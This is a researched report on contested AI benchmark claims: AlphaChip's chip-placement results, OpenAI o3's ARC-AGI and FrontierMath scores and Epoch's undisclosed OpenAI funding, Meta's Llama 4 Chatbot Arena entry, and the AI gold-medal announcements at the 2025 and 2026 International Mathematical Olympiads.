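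Pre-training did matter, as Google had said. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn at all when trained from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained version. The pre-trained version took 189 hours and needed 14% more wire than annealing, which took ten hours. To check that it was running AlphaChip properly, the group also tested it on Google's own Ariane file. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 Google had published for its own runs, while annealing reached 0.750.

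The proxy cost may be part of the problem. The group ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by proxy cost and by their measurements after wiring. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.09 for total lateness. AlphaChip can therefore get better at the task it is trained on without producing a faster chip. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it included only layouts with low proxy costs, and a narrow range does make any relationship look weaker. However, engineers have to choose between good layouts, so the agreement within that range still matters.

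Google still has a reasonable defence. It pre-trained the released program on TPU blocks, which may have prepared it poorly for these processors, and Goldie and colleagues say that the weights in the proxy cost need adjusting for older technologies. The retest also used 256 experience-gathering processes instead of 512, though Cheng and colleagues cite a finding by Google's own researchers that adding more mainly speeds up training. The retest shows that AlphaChip's advantage doesn't carry over to the designs that other people can test, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip fails on Google's chips.

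Cheng and colleagues report that other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, independently reproduced their annealing results. As of November 2025, they knew of no published case of outsiders reproducing the *Nature* paper's claims.

### Peer review at *Nature*

*Nature* reviewed the paper twice. Before publication, one referee asked for comparisons on the public test designs that academic researchers normally use, but *Nature* published the paper without those comparisons.

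In September 2023 *Nature* added a note warning readers that critics had questioned the performance claims and that its editors were investigating. Kahng's commentary was retracted the same month because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. The editors commissioned a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal's chief physical sciences editor told them in April 2024 that this review had found "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum in which Google's researchers described more of the method, including the starting positions.

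Google's researchers regard this as vindication, and it counts against the accusations of fraud. Independent reviewers had the critics' arguments and did not ask for a retraction or a correction. But *Nature* did not publicly explain why it removed the note, so critics could not see how the reviewers had dealt with each objection. The addendum also did not include the secret blocks, and no reviewer could tell from the text alone whether a better-tuned rival would have won on them.

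### Use in Google's own chips

Google's strongest evidence is an internal comparison, made in May 2020, of AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If two programs were equally good, AlphaChip would win by 13 to 4 or more only about 2% of the time. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google has not published the layouts or measurements, and says its software licences forbid public comparisons with the commercial programs.

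Google then built chips with AlphaChip's layouts, using 10 in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to prop up a research paper, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. The growing use is good evidence that experienced engineers find AlphaChip's layouts acceptable, but the critics' main complaint was never that the layouts were unacceptable. Nobody can tell from a working TPU how the same block would have turned out with annealing or newer commercial software, and only Google could make that comparison on its own blocks.

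The critics want Google to show results on shared designs instead. Patrick Madden, who has studied such comparisons for more than 20 years, told Communications of the ACM that "everybody has a secret sauce", which is why the field has public tests. Google has published a little work of this kind. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up with Google co-authors, used public contest designs, but each had only four to seven macros. Google did not provide any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM later asked for them. In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, publicly invited Dean and colleagues to submit their technical response for peer review.

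The dispute has damaged chip-design researchers' trust in Google's claims, and Cheng and colleagues write that difficulty reproducing Google's paper has slowed progress in their field. Chipmakers and chip-design software companies are divided. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chipmaker, announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. A vice president at Synopsys, which would lose business if AlphaChip replaced its software, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core chip-design algorithms hadn't "really panned out".

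## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, 2024 to 2025

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported record scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The public could not use the model yet. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3, so outsiders could run the tests themselves. The released model scored far lower on both benchmarks. By then it had also come out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had the answers to most of its problems.

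Epoch AI's *o3* ranks the released model 83rd of 240 on Epoch's general capability index, although the model ranked first when it came out.

### The ARC-AGI scores

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something new instead of recalling what it has learned. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. People find most of these puzzles easy, but language models did very badly for years. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in early 2024. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, reached 32%, and the best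 system of any kind before o3 reached 53%.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested o3 at OpenAI's invitation. It used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but pass through AI companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests their models. The model scored 76% within ARC Prize's usual spending limit and 88% without it.

According to ARC Prize's announcement, o3 produced six samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one, which took about 172 times as much computing. The announcement didn't explain how the system got from those samples to a final answer, and Chollet could only guess. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to about $200 in 2025. The new estimate would put the expensive run at around $34,000 per puzzle, for a score 12 percentage points higher. ARC Prize has since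 argued that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science" and that developers should always report cost together with accuracy, because they can raise accuracy by spending more.

OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. The rules allowed this, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for practice and keeps the test puzzles separate. But it made it less fair to compare o3 with models that had not been trained on the puzzles, and it was somewhat at odds with the test's purpose of measuring how well a system handles novelty. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

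Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", and noted that earlier models could not have matched it just by using more computing power. But he wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. As Data Phoenix reports, he also warned that the benchmark was becoming less useful. Other, much cheaper programs could already reach 81% on the fully private puzzles, some of them by brute force. A high score on ARC-AGI was therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than it would have been a few years earlier.

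### The o3 that people could use

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported results for the released model within a week of its launch. The model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, so its true score could be at most 60%.

At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, similar to the December scores, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so those 37 were not a fair sample. Its score on all 100 would have been about 30% if it had failed all the others and about 93% if it had solved them all. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and asked people not to report it as the model's score.

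OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one in the December test. The released model could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the internet. The released model also could not use as much computing power per question as the December model. Nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributed to the drop in score.

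The December result is still valid evidence of what OpenAI's best system could do at enormous expense, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get four months later. Both systems were called o3, which made the difference hard to see. The broader claim of progress was better supported. Similar reasoning models had levelled off at about 30% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and the released o3 scored much higher at an ordinary cost. But it scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize launched in March 2025.

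### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had paid mathematicians to write original problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not train on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or a formula, so grading is quick and objective. However, a model gets full marks for a correct answer even without a proof.

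Fortune (2025) reports that leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath problems at the time. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2%. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research leader, said during the launch that o3 reached this score with "aggressive" computing settings. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, whereas ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI test.

On the day of the announcement, Epoch posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the benchmark pointed this out in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying for the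 work or that it would receive the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in the same thread. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3. He called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition.

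Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why many contributors heard nothing about a sponsor.

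Some contributors were unhappy. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, said six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, according to AI News' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*. On LessWrong, people argued that some contributors had thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and might have refused to help a developer measure its own progress. It's hard to tell from six mathematicians and a forum thread how common these feelings were among the more than 60 people who wrote problems.

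Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters told him to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't reassure them much, because outsiders might be unable to check it and companies often train on data without noticing.

The promise also didn't cover using FrontierMath to choose between models or training methods. Suppose OpenAI has ten experimental versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on FrontierMath. Even if no version has trained on the problems, this favours whatever happens to work on this particular test, and after many such choices the final score will overstate how well the model does on new problems. OpenAI could also have tested frequently to learn which training methods worked, which its rivals could not do. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but it had the means to,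 and readers of the December announcement didn't know that.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It now states OpenAI's role on its results pages. In its notes on a 2025 test of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, it also discloses that xAI paid for the test and had no say over publication.

### What the held-out problems show

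Epoch's main technical remedy was the held-out set, a group of problems whose solutions the developer has never seen. Epoch can compare a model's score on this set with its score on comparable problems whose solutions the developer has. A model that has memorised those solutions should do better on the second group.

This set could not be used to verify OpenAI's December score because it was unfinished, although Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it was complete. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the 25% score. Glazer personally believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems.

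The arrangement has since grown. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes OpenAI's access to the benchmark's first version, which by then had four tiers of difficulty. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, but solutions to only 237 of them. Epoch added Tier 4, which has 48 private research-level problems, in 2025. OpenAI had 28 of these with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. Withholding the problems as well as the solutions is safer, because a company that has only the problems could still pay someone to solve them.

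OpenAI's later models show no clear sign of memorisation:

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. But the comparison could miss a modest advantage. With 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the gap would have to be around 15 percentage points to confidently rule out chance.

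These figures are for later models, so they can't prove that the December o3 wasn't trained on the problems. The released o3's score is some indirect evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the test, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above the roughly 10% that Epoch measured. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI trained any version of o3 on the problems.

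### Why Epoch's score was lower

Epoch published its own result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presented the gap between that result and OpenAI's figure as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. The two tests differed in nearly every important condition.

| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |
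| Model | Unreleased o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Computing | High, amount unpublished | At most 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Scaffold | Internal, unpublished | Epoch's own, with Python |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. The change of model could also explain the gap.

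The problem set can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 could solve none of the problems Epoch had added, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%. The added problems may have been somewhat harder, but other conditions must have mattered too.

Computing power is probably a large part of the explanation. Chen had said that OpenAI used a lot of it, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model could not use as much as the December model. Epoch's limit was also tight, since a reasoning model can use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on one hard problem. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens, because newer models kept reaching it.

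The scaffold's effect is harder to judge, because Epoch let the model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds at a time but OpenAI has not published what its scaffold allowed. The effect of the new model is just as uncertain. The ARC-AGI results suggest that the released o3 was weaker than the December version, but the December version had been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles, so those results may overstate the difference in mathematics. Separating the four causes would require running the December model in Epoch's scaffold on Epoch's problems, and only OpenAI has that model.

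The low score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI invented the high one. OpenAI said that the high score depended on aggressive computing settings, but not how much computing it had used, so readers couldn't predict what score an ordinary user would get.

A score of 25% would have been hard to interpret even if fully documented. FrontierMath's easier tiers start with undergraduate problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains, and a model may easily solve some of the supposedly hard ones. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, points out that outsiders who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score reflects deeper reasoning or just more easy problems solved.

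In June 2026 Epoch also finished an audit that found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All models score higher on the corrected version, though their ranking is similar. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% both came from the flawed version, so both probably understate what o3 could do.

### Both benchmarks in late 2026

Models can now solve nearly all of FrontierMath. When the corrected version came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model of that name had scored 98% on Tier 4. Epoch has started a new benchmark of problems that mathematicians had not solved.

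Scores on ARC-AGI have also risen. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists a winning score of 24% in the 2025 competition, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91%. Competitors have to publish their programs and run them offline, so these scores are easier to check than the December 2024 ones.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal, and has revived the argument about test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning between steps. The higher score cost less, about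 $19,000 for the whole test against $26,000, so extra spending can't explain the difference this time.

Much of the press compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard scaffold. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score with clear labels. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that the model is AGI.

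### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta had a similar problem the same month OpenAI released o3. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417, which put it second. Meta's announcement described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version", but the version of Maverick that people could download was different. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena, the site's operator, added it.

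OpenAI's December model ran with more computing power than customers would get. Meta had instead tuned its LMArena entry to please the kind of people who vote on the site. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected of developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests between models so that people could judge the answers, and it changed its policy to require fair and reproducible entries.

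## Gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly enough for a gold medal. Unlike FrontierMath's problems, the olympiad's are public, and both companies published their models' proofs for anyone to check. People therefore argued less about the score than about how the models had produced the proofs, who had marked them and whether OpenAI had announced its result too early.

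### The contest and its marking

The IMO began in 1959 and is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points. Contestants must write full proofs, so a correct answer alone earns few points.

Mathematicians called coordinators mark the proofs. They follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from the contestant's team leader and consult other coordinators to keep the marks consistent, according to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a forum post by a 2025 coordinator. Evan Chen, a US team coach who blogs as vEnhance, recalls that coordinators start by trying the problem themselves, and that the first draft of one marking scheme took nearly all day.

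The olympiad's jury awards medals based on that year's scores, as *imo medal boundaries* explains, so the score needed for gold can vary. In 2025 it was 35 points, equal to five complete solutions. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and five of those had full marks.

Google DeepMind had come close to gold a year earlier, when two specialised programs scored 28 points, enough for silver. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the programs needed two to three days. In 2025 both companies' models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

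### What the companies disclosed

Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result on Saturday 19 July. Google announced its result on Monday 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The table compares what OpenAI's researchers said at the time with Google's announcement.

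| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental reasoning model, unreleased | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, unreleased |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | "Within the 4.5-hour competition time limit"; number of sessions undisclosed |
| Computing power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tools | None, and no internet | Undisclosed |
| Parallel attempts | Undisclosed | Explored several solutions at once; number undisclosed |
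| Preparation | Training on selected high-quality mathematics | Extra training on problem-solving and proofs; access to a selected collection of solutions |
| Hints | Undisclosed | General tips on olympiad problems; wording undisclosed |
| Problem 6 | No answer | Undisclosed whether the model submitted one |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists, names undisclosed | IMO coordinators |
| Published | The five proofs | The five proofs |

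Wei said OpenAI had tested its model under the same rules as the students. That was true of the time limit, but, as with AlphaZero's four hours of training, the time means little without knowing how much computing power was used, which neither company disclosed.

Google's time limit is also unclear. *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), a thread Andy Jiang started on a forum for Lean users, quotes one reader who took the wording to mean that Gemini had used only one session, half the time the students got. The wording could equally mean that Gemini kept to the limit on both days. Luong and Lockhart also don't explain whether Gemini could consult the collection of solutions during the test, which would have made it an open-book exam. Noam Brown, another member of OpenAI's team, said its model had not looked anything up.

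### The dispute over timing

In June 2025, Joseph Myers, an experienced olympiad coordinator, warned that AI companies in a hurry might announce results while many of the people qualified to comment were still at the olympiad or travelling home. He wrote this in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), another of Jiang's threads. OpenAI announced its result on the day of the closing ceremony, and the people involved have given different accounts of what the organisers had asked for.

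- Harmonic, a startup whose system also took part, said the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July, nine days after the ceremony. An unnamed person involved told Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, that these companies had agreed to the date at meetings on 16 July.
- Brown said OpenAI was not working with the olympiad. The organisers had emailed about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in Lean, and OpenAI had declined because its model worked in ordinary language. Just before the announcement, Brown told one board member about it. By Brown's account, this person asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and it did.
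- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Google had since received permission to publish.
- Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. Myers then reported a general feeling among the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce so soon. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week.

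The accounts conflict on whether the closing ceremony had ended when OpenAI made its announcement. A coordinator told Samin that it had not, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. But *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader who disapproved of the announcement, puts the announcement within an hour of the students getting their medals. Myers objected that it came before the closing party. Both accounts fit better with Brown's version, that the ceremony had ended.

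The accounts also differ on how long companies were supposed to wait, but on this point they may all be true. The companies that cooperated with the olympiad could have agreed to wait until 28 July, while one board member asked OpenAI for a shorter wait. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" implies that the longer wait applied to OpenAI too, but nobody has published a message from the board telling OpenAI this. The available evidence shows that OpenAI decided not to work with the organisers, and so never had to accept their conditions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

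Google also announced its result before 28 July, bringing the announcement forward after OpenAI's, but it had permission. Willison (2025) mentioned a rumour that Google had only been waiting for its public relations staff, then corrected it, in a link post on *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

The timing lost OpenAI goodwill among mathematicians who work with Lean, many of whom have ties to the olympiad. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a thread started by the researcher Justin Asher, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called the early announcement "quite distasteful". Asher, who admired the result, agreed to stop discussing it until the other companies had announced theirs. Myers saw the episode as typical of AI companies that take whatever they want. He also complained that programs collecting data for AI companies had overloaded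 the olympiad's scoring system and forced the organisers to take down the public scoreboard. These complaints were about the companies' conduct and gave no reason to doubt the proofs.

### What "officially graded" meant

In a statement on the closing day, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. But he also said that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

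Two days later, Google's announcement quoted Dolinar confirming its 35 points and calling the proofs clear and precise. Luong and Lockhart wrote that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the same criteria as the students' work. In a closing note, they added that the review did not cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. This is consistent with the earlier statement by Dolinar, who vouched for the proofs and not for how Google had obtained them.

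Two of the olympiad's graders objected even to the claim of official grading. One, writing in *IMO 2025*, called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from submitting work through a channel approved by everyone in charge of the marking. Both graders described company employees walking around with laptops after the closing ceremony, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Neither named the company, so these accounts don't establish how Google's proofs were marked.

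*A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* adds that there were no formal rules for AI participation. A company could therefore keep a bad score private, whereas the olympiad publishes every student's mark, even a zero.

Myers had described a better procedure in June. Companies would arrange the marking with the organisers well in advance, and the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the AI's. If the AI made many attempts, it would have to choose what to submit without help from its developers. Google came closer to this than OpenAI, because coordinators marked its proofs. Neither company explained how it arrived at the version it submitted.

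Informal marking matters less for complete proofs than for partial ones, because the details of a marking scheme mostly concern partial credit. But the lowest gold score was 35, so each model would have dropped to silver if it had lost a single point on its five proofs. The risk was greater for OpenAI because its model wrote in clipped half-sentences. One participant in Jiang's thread could not understand them at all, and another forum user had seen people say they would take points off a student who wrote like that. The three medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs had to agree on every mark, but OpenAI had arranged the marking itself.

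Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that both models had solved the five problems without logical gaps, and called the reasoning in OpenAI's proofs perfectly human-like despite the odd phrasing. Google's score is therefore secure and OpenAI's is very probably right, though no coordinator is known to have marked its proofs.

### Tao's argument about the format

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, made the best-known criticism. Writing on the social network Mastodon, Tao argued that AI's ability at a task is not a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help the AI gets. He asked readers to imagine that the leader of a six-student team changed the format of the olympiad in some of these ways:

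- giving the students several days for each problem, or putting them in a machine in which months pass for them during the exam
- rewriting the problems in a form the students find easier
- letting them use calculators, textbooks, proof-checking software or the internet
- letting all six work on the same problem and share their progress and dead ends
- pointing them towards promising approaches and away from bad ones
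- collecting six solutions to each problem and submitting only the best
- quietly withdrawing the team if nobody finds a good solution.

The students would still write every solution, but Tao thought a team that might not always win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules.

Best-of-n arithmetic supports this. A student who has a 40% chance of solving each problem and earns nothing for a failed attempt would average about 17 points working alone. If six such students attempted every problem independently and their leader always spotted a correct solution when there was one, the average would rise to 40.

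Tao urged caution about simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless the test follows a controlled method that the competing companies did not choose themselves. He said he would not comment on a company's self-reported result if the company had not disclosed its method before the competition, and later added that this was not aimed at any one company.

Some of these changes clearly did not apply in 2025. Both models worked from the official wording, and neither had several days. Google's parallel search resembles students working together, and Google gave its model some general tips. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much selection took place. The last item on Tao's list applies most clearly to OpenAI, which had no arrangement with the organisers and could have said nothing if its model had done badly.

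If the question is whether AI can solve such problems at all, it matters little whether one copy of a model found the proof or a thousand did, because anyone who can afford a thousand copies can run them. The number of copies matters much more when ranking Google's model against OpenAI's, or either model against a 17-year-old. The mathematician Emily Riehl objected to the comparison with students in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, writing that students would probably also score higher if several could work separately and hand in only the best solution.

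### Public models on the same problems

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to five publicly available models. Each model attempted each problem four times. For each attempt, it wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and MathArena graded the winner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 31%, or 13 points. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 11.9%, or 5 points.

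Riehl wrote that none of the five models had produced a completely correct solution. But Epoch AI reports that Gemini solved problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. No public model solved problem 1, the easiest for people.

A UCLA professor soon reported getting solutions to all five problems from the same Gemini model, using a more elaborate scaffold and no further training. According to a comment under *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, the prompts included hints to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. People had chosen these hints after the problems became public, and Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified the result. If the result is correct, a change of format took one model from 13 points to gold, an effect Tao had warned about.

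Epoch AI also argued that the gold medals revealed little about how far AI had advanced, because the problems happened to be unsuitable for measuring it. Chen, the US coach, rated the difficulty of the six problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, on a scale where 5 is very easy for a contestant and 50 is "brutal". An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had five easy-to-medium problems and one exceptionally hard one. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

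AI systems had already solved problems harder than the first five at the 2025 IMO. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Google's specialised AlphaProof program had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. A model that could solve problems as hard as these, but no harder, would have scored 35 in 2025 if it made no mistakes.

Problem 3, the hardest of the five, shows what Epoch AI meant by calling several of them straightforward. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, where for every a and b

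f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)

The contestant has to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. The obvious first step is to set b equal to a. Then f(a) divides a^a − f(a)^f(a), and since it also divides f(a)^f(a), it must divide a^a. Trying prime numbers next shows that, apart from one simple case, every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work shows that f(n) is never more than 4n. Both models followed this route, as human solvers do.

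Problem 1 was harder for the models than for people. It involves covering a triangle of dots with straight lines. A person can see that in any large triangle one of the lines must run along a side, and that removing this side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, but both models needed paragraphs of algebra.

Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five of its proofs were sound, although no computer program could check proofs written in ordinary language. Wei told Scientific American that the missing answer to problem 6 was similar progress, because OpenAI's model had recognised that it didn't have a solution instead of making one up. This is useful if the model does it consistently, but one unanswered problem can't show that it does.

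### Later models and the 2026 olympiad

The strongest evidence against the sceptics came from later models, which made gold-level scores routine within a year. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported that all scored 42 out of 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool maker Cline, describes a test in which the graders did not know which model had written each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points in a run that cost 12 cents. That was above the 2026 gold cutoff of 29 but would have missed gold in 2025.

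These results make it much harder to believe that the 2025 scores depended on a one-off trick. They also give some support to OpenAI's larger claim that it had used general methods instead of building a system for olympiads. Jiang had objected in Asher's thread that general training methods can still produce a specialised model, as they did with DeepMind's Go programs. OpenAI has since offered olympiad-level ability in models that do many other kinds of work, but this doesn't show how specialised the 2025 model was.

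The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their AI systems. Huawei announced one for Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, announced one for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students earned perfect scores.

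The handling of AI entries seems to have been more orderly than in 2025. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had a set time to submit their answers. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help during the test and that the olympiad's organisers graded its proofs. These conditions address some of the complaints about 2025, especially the marking at the closing party.

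The main description of the rules for AI entries comes from Xiaohongshu, a company that did well, and the olympiad does not appear to have published any itself. The IMO regulations provide only for teams of students from invited countries. Xiaohongshu's account leaves out how long the time limit was, whether companies could use tools, how much computing power they could use and how many attempts a model could make before choosing one. It also leaves unclear whether the olympiad would have published a bad score. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu's result on 22 July, two days after the date Chen gives for the end of the olympiad. If the organisers had adopted the week-long wait that coordinators wanted in 2025, the companies did not follow it.

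## OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, and the tests mathematicians then set

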